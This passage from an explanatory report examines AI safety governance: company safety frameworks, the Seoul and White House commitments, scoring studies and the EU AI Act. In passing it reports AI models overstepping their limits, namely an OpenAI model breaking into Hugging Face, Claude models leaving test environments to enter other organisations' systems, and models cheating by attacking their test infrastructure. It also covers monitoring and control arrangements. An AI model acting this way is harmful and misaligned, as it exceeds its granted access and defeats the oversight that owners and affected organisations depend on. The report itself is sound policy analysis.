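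Governments can agree on principles much faster than on laws. The AI Act's recruitment rules will start to apply eight and a half years after countries adopted the OECD's principles. If governments had waited for detailed legislation, they would have had no common position in the meantime. Agreeing quickly meant leaving words such as "fairness" undefined.

Published principles also give critics a standard to judge companies by. Google's employees could point to what their company said about itself, and researchers have since scored AI companies against their own promises. Even the team behind the first ACM experiment saw value in having a code. In an announcement by NC State (2018), the researchers' university, Murphy-Hill called keeping it up to date "an admirable thing for ACM to do". But principles have to be specific to serve this purpose. A critic can identify a breach of UNESCO's statement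 that no one should use AI for social scoring, but a promise to be fair is too vague for that, as the two ranking tools show.

Some principles have become law. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The AI Act's preamble refers to these guidelines, and the Act made transparency, human oversight and technical robustness legal requirements for high-risk systems. Environmental well-being, another of the seven, remained largely voluntary. Legislators had to add most of what the critics found missing, including definitions, supervisors and fines.

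Mittelstadt suggested that the principles-based approach to AI ethics could count as a success if it led to a unified regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data AI systems process. The AI Act provides a common framework across the EU but does not include those duties.

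## What do AI companies' own safety frameworks promise?

A published safety framework goes further than a list of principles because the AI developer says in advance what would make it act. The developer names a dangerous ability, explains how it will test for it, and commits to safeguards if a model has it. Outsiders can then check some of the company's actions against what it wrote.

### From a named risk to a decision to wait

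The frameworks differ in detail, but most follow the same five steps:

1. The company names a severe risk and works out how the harm could come about. A common example is a model that helps someone with little training to make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a capability threshold for that risk.
3. It tests its new models to see whether any has reached the threshold.
4. If one has, the company applies the safeguards tied to that threshold. Some prevent misuse, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and others stop thieves from copying the model.
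5. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company holds the model back, by delaying its release or, for the most dangerous abilities, by stopping its development.

A model that refuses a question during testing may still be able to answer it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers therefore use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and they give it the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

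OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds. A model at the "High" level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of danger. It needs safeguards during development as well, because it could do harm before its release if someone stole it or if it acted against instructions inside the company's network.

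OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The company's leaders can accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees them. Outside experts may give an opinion but have no vote.

### How OpenAI handled its first Critical model

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, given the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

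On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and that it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

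OpenAI had another reason for caution because a different unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face in July, the incident behind California's lawsuit. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

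OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

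The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards were now good enough for a release. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models had very hard tasks and could cheat by attacking the systems around them. The earlier model, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, and it has since released Astra to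 the public.

The framework clearly affected what OpenAI did, since the company accepted delays and extra costs. But OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. It paused some training, continued the rest under tighter controls, and confirmed the Critical rating only after restarting the large run. If its new security rules supplied the missing Critical standard, as OpenAI could argue, then it wrote that standard in the same weeks it was deciding whether Astra met it.

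In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still planning the update on 18 August 2026, and on 1 September it assessed Astra against the 2025 version. That version sets no minimum refusal rate, so readers can't tell whether Astra's 91.5% met a target or was only better than the previous model's score.

### Three frameworks compared

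On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as the latest. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | 3, September 2025 |
| Risks with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI |
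| If safeguards aren't ready | Must delay the most capable models, but only if it has a clear lead or all close rivals have strong safeguards | No release at High; development halts at Critical | No release until an internal body accepts the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
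| Threshold for bias | None | None | None |

Misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable.

The companies disagree about which risks belong on the list. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, so Astra's hacking ability alone would not have crossed any threshold in its policy. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

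None of the three frameworks would help applicants whom the ranking tool treats unfairly. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A tool that marked down every woman who applied to the supermarket would cause far less harm than that. OpenAI also tracks only harms that people could not have caused with the tools available in about 2021, and employers were discriminating long before then. Its framework mentions preventing bias only in passing, as something the company studies elsewhere. Anthropic also leaves non-catastrophic risks to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

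This narrow focus is deliberate and reasonable, because a team looking for signs of a biological weapon shouldn't also have to decide what counts as a fair shortlist. But a company can fully comply with its safety framework and still sell a biased model.

### The promise made in Seoul

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had safety frameworks before governments asked for them. Other companies followed after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, hosted by the South Korean and UK governments. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four more joined later.

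The signatories promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They would define the level at which a risk became intolerable and explain how they would stay below it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below that level.

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, several of them, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, in the last days before the deadline, the Paris summit. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft by then and published its final version in August 2025. Mistral AI of France and Zhipu of China signed in Seoul but were not among the twelve. The Seoul text has no penalty for missing the deadline, but California now requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework.

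The summit still helped spread safety frameworks from a few laboratories to companies on three continents within a year. It had less effect on the frameworks' quality, because a signatory could meet the deadline with a short, vague document.

### Twelve frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that quality. The team worked at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions.

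Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not doing what a competitor has already committed to do, though a company that did all of this would still miss almost half the marks.

The gap was widest in governance, where the best available practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Companies can copy governance practices from other industries without new science, for example by appointing a senior risk officer. Only Anthropic described such a role in detail, and the median score on that criterion was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. In risk analysis, the best available practices would score only 39%, perhaps because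 some of the methods it needs do not exist yet.

Other weaknesses affected most of the group:

- Companies did not say how much risk they would accept. A usable limit combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is, and every company scored below 25% on setting one. OpenAI, for instance, puts numbers on severe harm but not on the probability of it that the company would tolerate.
- Most scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. They tested for dangers already on their lists, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and had no process for finding others.
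- They kept their options open. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" governed decisions as important as pausing development, and it was often unclear who could veto a release.
- For the risk of losing control of an AI system, companies mostly described research they hoped to do, not safeguards they would use.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. A company may have good reasons to change its framework as it learns more. But unless it publishes a list of changes with the reasons for them, outsiders can't tell whether it has improved the framework or backed away from its commitments.

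The scores measure only documents, and a company might do more or less than it writes down. A framework can also stay the same while the people who apply it change. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

The researchers gave marks for having a commitment and did not assess how well it would work, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company is 18% safe. Many of the marks also depended on their judgement. A company with a different view of good risk management would lose marks, because the benchmark came from an earlier proposal, whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was also on the scoring team. Airlines and nuclear operators have had decades of accidents to learn from, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a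 field as young as AI risk management.

The complaint about vague wording doesn't depend on the comparison with aviation, though. If a company promises to pause "as appropriate", nobody can show that it broke the promise.

At least one of the scores is also out of date. Anthropic received its 34% before it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and it has revised the new version four times since. OpenAI has announced that it will change its framework too.

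### Anthropic's promise to pause, and what replaced it

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic made one exception in a footnote to the policy: it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures.

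Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the general promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that every developer of highly capable models make a strong argument that the models will not cause a catastrophe, but says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations on its own.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the total danger from AI depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

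Anthropic's two remaining firm promises to delay apply only to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the model is safe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case, it will match their safeguards or delay until it can. Neither promise applies when the evidence is unclear or when one close competitor is careless. Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

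Stelling and colleagues had warned about this kind of clause two months earlier. Several companies already measured their risks against those of competitors, which could lower standards across the industry. One company could relax its safeguards because another had, and a third could then cite both to justify doing the same.

Under OpenAI's framework, if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic relies more on procedure. When a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the risks competitors already pose, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect Anthropic's public mission, must both approve the risk report.

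Anthropic's reasoning is coherent, since a pause by one company might well achieve little. But under the old promise a pause was the default, and rivals' conduct mattered only if Anthropic used the exception in the footnote. Unless it did, employees, customers and governments could hold the company to its promise without knowing anything about its competitors. Now they have to rely on Anthropic's view of the competition. The Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks had no exception for what rivals were doing.

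In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, some of which outside experts must review, and a "roadmap" of public safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal system that could defeat Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward scheme for finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result, but the goal was specific enough that the company could have missed it.

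Smaller revisions have loosened some requirements and tightened others. Anthropic (2026) reports that it completed a round of tests in 2024 three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the short deadline had led to rushed and less useful tests. In April 2026 it tightened the policy by allowing the trust to demand an outside review of any risk report.

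In July 2026, Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated research. One way for a model to cross it is to double the pace of AI progress, so that two years' improvement happens in one. If AI systems normally became nine times more powerful each year, on a measure that combines computing power and better methods, they would have to become about 81 times more powerful in a year (nine times nine). Anthropic said the threshold would not be met if AI tools were only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, because progress would then continue at its usual rate. This is a fair reading of a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but it also means that AI could do much of the work at a laboratory without triggering the strictest rules.

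Anthropic publishes a history of its revisions and the reasons for them, whereas the changes that Stelling and colleagues criticised were unexplained. Readers can see that the company has weakened a promise and judge its reasons, but they cannot reverse the decision.

The policy also allows Anthropic to be more cautious than it requires. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic maintained that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that by November the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

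On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause did not cover development, and Amodei still considers pausing development neither feasible nor desirable.

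### A proposal for speed limits set by law

A law could make every developer slow down, whereas a pause by one developer may achieve little. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation for frontier AI that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and place independent evaluators inside the companies. It would also set "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier development more generally.

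Unlike the existing frameworks, a law would apply to every developer it covered, so a careful company would have less reason to fear that a careless one would overtake it. A speed limit would also restrict how fast AI improves, whereas most thresholds in the frameworks concern a particular dangerous ability, such as designing a weapon. A US law would not bind developers in China, but Amodei separately wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety.

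Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. Amodei argues that the company can raise the industry's standards more effectively when it leads, and a limit on pace could make it harder for competitors to catch up. But Anthropic has acted on one proposal before any law required it, by starting work with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's.

Legislators would also need a way to measure the pace of AI progress. Anthropic revised its definition of the automated-research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A regulator is unlikely to find such a limit easier to define than a company with full access to its own models.

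## Do companies keep their voluntary commitments?

AI companies have visibly kept some of their promises, but they have published too little for outsiders to tell whether they have kept many others. The most detailed evidence concerns the commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. Wang and colleagues scored each company by comparing its commitments with what it had published by the end of 2024, and the average score was 53%.

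### Eight promises and 30 questions

The three-page White House document set no criteria for success, so Wang and colleagues split its eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the document's wording. For example, the promise to research AI's risks to society became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

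Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on 30 indicators, giving a source and a quotation for each of the 480 judgements. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team discussed the rest. The team accepted only what a company had published itself, so leaks and newspaper stories did not affect the scores.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Have insiders and outsiders test models by attacking them (red teaming) | 3 | 35% |
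| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges, and educate workers and citizens | 3 | 35% |

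OpenAI scored highest at 83%, ahead of Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed first scored much higher than the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's businesses better.

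The lowest average, 17%, was for protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) each met two of the three indicators. Palantir has a zero in the paper's text but full marks in a table, which would raise the average to 23%.

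### Why a zero may only mean silence

A company scored zero on an indicator when the researchers found no adequate public evidence that it had done what it promised. But only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might keep quiet about an excellent system for catching employees who try to steal a model, because a description could help thieves. The 17% is therefore weak evidence that companies leave their models unguarded, and better evidence that the public can't find out whether they do. For each security indicator, at least one company disclosed enough to meet it, which suggests that the others could disclose more without much danger.

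Secrecy is a less plausible explanation for low scores on other commitments. Companies promised bounties or prizes to outsiders who report flaws in their AI systems, which only works if outsiders know about the rewards. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment, most of them probably because they hadn't offered any.

Some scores are too generous. The 92% average for helping people recognise AI-generated content includes eight companies that got full marks by default because they made no audio or image models. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still the best result on any commitment. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company was doing something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone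 from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

Companies sometimes judged their own compliance even more generously. Meta counted published material about its models as sharing information with other companies and governments, but the researchers required sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for finding security flaws but didn't say that they covered its AI systems.

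The commitments were more specific about bias than most of the company frameworks that followed. They listed discrimination among the risks that red teams should look for, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered the whole list. A software firm that built its applicant-ranking tool on another signatory's model would have had no public assurance that the model had been tested for every listed risk.

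The scores don't measure whether the promises changed what companies did. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. The study also didn't compare them with companies that never signed.

Wang and colleagues made three recommendations for future commitments:

1. Make them precise. Each should state a goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it.
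2. Target them. Several signatories that mostly don't develop models had promised to guard model weights. Promises should fit a particular company, or a particular role in the supply chain.
3. Let the public verify them. Companies could, for example, publish a report six months after signing that explains what they did about each promise and whether they would have done it anyway.

In 2024, Meta and Microsoft made voluntary commitments to the White House on sexual images made or shared without consent, and they took on different duties because they run different platforms. Anthropic lists its commitments on a web page with what it has done about each, though Anthropic itself decides what to include.

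### A panel's grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators of responsible conduct, whether or not the companies had committed to them. The institute's staff collected public documents and answers to a company survey up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

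| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | C- |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F | F |

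Companies got their lowest grades, none higher than a D+, for "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of AI systems much more capable than today's.

The grades depend heavily on the panel. Each of the seven experts decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether the experts agreed. The institute campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and one panellist runs a group that lobbies for AI regulation. A company whose leaders think those risks are exaggerated will do badly on existential safety even if it keeps its promises. Mistral scored lower partly for that reason. Even so, the top three companies were also the top three in Wang and colleagues' ranking, which used a different method and mostly different criteria.

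Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Mistral both promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. When the panel graded the companies, Z.ai still had no published framework, and the panel was still asking Mistral for a full one. Because the promise was to publish, failing to do so is itself a breach.

The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. The same four companies have gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models since 2024. A company that rewrites a promise before acting against it hasn't technically broken it. A study like Wang and colleagues' would miss such changes because it scores companies against a text they can't edit.

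In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios concluded from the index that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. But public scoring seems to get companies to disclose more. Five companies answered the institute's survey for the first time for the December 2025 edition, according to Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025).

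### The White House accord of September 2026

AI companies made their newest promises on 29 September 2026, when the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed, as did Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The document is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

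As Mascellino describes it, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking into systems or gaining access to them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
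3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

The wording on hacking follows several incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents during testing.

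Eleven of the 16 companies that made promises to the Biden White House did not sign the new self-policing accord, among them Microsoft, Amazon and Apple. No Chinese or European developer signed it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, add that the signatories were already taking some of the measures in it or had promised to.

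The accord sets no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding" and talked of appointing about ten people to oversee it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Asked about misuse, Trump said that the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can treat a broken promise as deception, and companies may conclude that the White House does not see FTC enforcement as urgent.

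Pressure would then have to come from the administration, which has close ties to the industry. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political fund aligned with Trump, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Nothing suggests the money bought softer terms, but a regulator with legal duties would be less influenced by the president's goodwill towards the companies.

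The administration has since followed up. In October its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting. It commissioned a report on AI risks and asked Emil Michael, now one of its vice chairs, to set up a way of reporting incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. On 3 December the White House published dates that the task force had agreed with the six companies. Stan lists them:

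- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal safety team, hire its outside auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee.

A company could meet all three December deadlines without changing anything about a model.

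### Does the accord fix the faults of 2023?

Of Wang and colleagues' three recommendations, the accord best follows the one on precision, though only partly. Checking whether each company has hired an auditor by New Year's Day will be easier than checking most of the 2023 promises. The wording on hacking also gives outsiders something to look for, since another break-in like those Anthropic reported would count against the company responsible. But the accord doesn't say what makes controls "robust", and the minimum standards due in January are internal, so a company with low standards could meet them easily.

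The accord is also better targeted. It addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models, so signing it doesn't commit firms to guarding models they don't have. But its four layers are the same for every company, even though Nvidia mainly sells chips and has a very different business from OpenAI's. A bigger weakness is that Microsoft and Amazon have promised nothing under the accord. They scored 73% and 67% on the 2023 commitments, both well above Nvidia's 50%.

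Public verification remains the weakest point. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the findings to be published. The public will see the roadmaps but may be unable to tell a company with a good audit from one with a bad audit. If Wang and colleagues repeated their study on the accord, they would again have to guess what a zero meant. Even the board will learn only as much as the auditor's skills and access allow. The third layer requires an auditor to get into the models, which Trump told reporters is very hard for outsiders because the models are so complex.

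The accord is also narrower than the promises companies made in 2023, which included vague commitments to test for discrimination and research harmful bias. It names only cyber, biological and chemical risks, so it does not help an applicant whom the ranking tool treats unfairly.

### Are voluntary promises better than waiting for a law?

The best argument for voluntary commitments, as for principles, is speed. The accord's last deadline is four months after its signing, while the AI Act's recruitment rules will start three and a half years after the EU adopted the Act. In Washington, the alternative to a voluntary commitment has so far been nothing, because Congress can't agree on a law. After the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological advances had made obsolete the proposals in an earlier House task force report. A law can become obsolete in the same way, and it is harder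 to replace than a voluntary commitment.

Flexibility is another advantage. Wang and colleagues, despite their criticism, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different ways of reaching a goal. Companies can also use one approach in several countries and look beyond limiting their legal risk. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in ways of making models safe. If nobody yet knows the best way to monitor a model that might hack its way out of a test, a law requiring one method could lock in the wrong one.

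The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers markets to regulation, gave the accord only a qualified welcome. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) sees it as a path towards a self-regulation standard and "in many ways a positive step", but says that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

Supporters such as Wildeford also hope that promises will show legislators what works. The accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI now before Congress or in draft, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The first audits under the accord could help legislators with this work by showing what an evaluator needs to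 see and how long an audit takes. But Congress can learn from the audits only if companies share the results beyond their boards, which the accord doesn't require.

The government also has to want to legislate. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose, and Trump rejected calls for guardrails on AI on the day he signed the accord.

Critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves when doing so is against their interests. Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the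 security of its models months before one of them broke into Hugging Face, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. If that account is right, the company didn't listen to staff who were doing roughly the work called for in the accord's second layer.

Wang and colleagues point out that even willing companies face a problem, because some goals need suppliers and competitors to change together, and a voluntary measure is less likely than a law to change a whole market. Announcing a commitment can also make the public think that a company has acted when it hasn't. In this case, the public doesn't seem to have been reassured before the signing. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken in the week or so before it, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

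The chemical industry made voluntary commitments long before AI companies did. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical manufacturers' association responded later that decade with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that its members had to adopt. In its early years the programme had no outside audits and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the members' toxic emissions with those of chemical companies that hadn't joined. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was evidence that they improved more slowly.

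The chemical industry's record isn't enough to predict what AI companies will do. The accord has an outside auditor, which Responsible Care originally lacked, and six of the most closely watched companies in the world may care more about embarrassment than an obscure chemical manufacturer would. But King and Lenox had better data than anyone studying AI commitments has had. US law required chemical plants, whether or not they were members, to report how much of each listed toxic substance they released, and the government published the figures. Wang and colleagues had to rely on what the AI companies chose to disclose.

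## What does the EU AI Act require?

The EU AI Act allows public authorities to demand a company's documents, order it to withdraw a product and fine it, whereas the White House accord lets companies decide what the public learns about their safety controls. The Act applies to companies outside Europe if they sell AI systems in the EU or if people there use their systems' output. A company's obligations depend mainly on the purpose of its system.

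### Four levels of risk

The Act bans some uses of AI and sets heavy requirements for high-risk systems. For a third group, such as chatbots and tools for making deepfakes, the main requirement is that people be told they are dealing with AI or looking at its output. The Act requires almost nothing of other systems, such as spam filters. General-purpose models have their own rules.

The original bans cover eight practices, including social scoring, scraping the internet for faces to build a recognition database, and using only someone's personality or profile to predict that they will commit a crime. Some bans have exceptions. Police may use live facial recognition in public places to find a missing person, prevent a terrorist attack or locate a suspect in certain serious crimes, but they normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first.

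The applicant-ranking tool is legal. A version that judged applicants' emotions from their faces in video interviews would probably break the ban on emotion recognition at work, which has exceptions only for medical or safety reasons.

### Two routes to high-risk status

The first route is through product safety law. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, sets out two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by listed EU laws, or be such a product itself, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Software that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger could qualify, but software that only shortens waiting times would not, unless its failure could endanger someone.

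The second route is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas:

- biometrics, such as facial recognition
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

The employment entry names systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so it covers the ranking tool.

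A provider can claim an exemption from this second route if its system poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result
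- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

The software firm can't claim the exemption by arguing that its tool only prepares for a decision by the supermarket's managers, because the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work, and a tool that ranks people by their CVs does this. The firm would have a much stronger claim if its tool only converted CVs into a standard format.

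A provider can claim the exemption without an authority's approval. It must record its assessment before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to a national authority on request.

### What the software firm and the supermarket must do

Once the high-risk rules apply, the software firm will have to build the ranking tool to meet a list of requirements. It must:

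- identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and repeat the process throughout the tool's life
- use relevant and sufficiently representative training data, and examine it for bias
- write technical documentation that shows how the tool complies
- make the tool keep automatic logs
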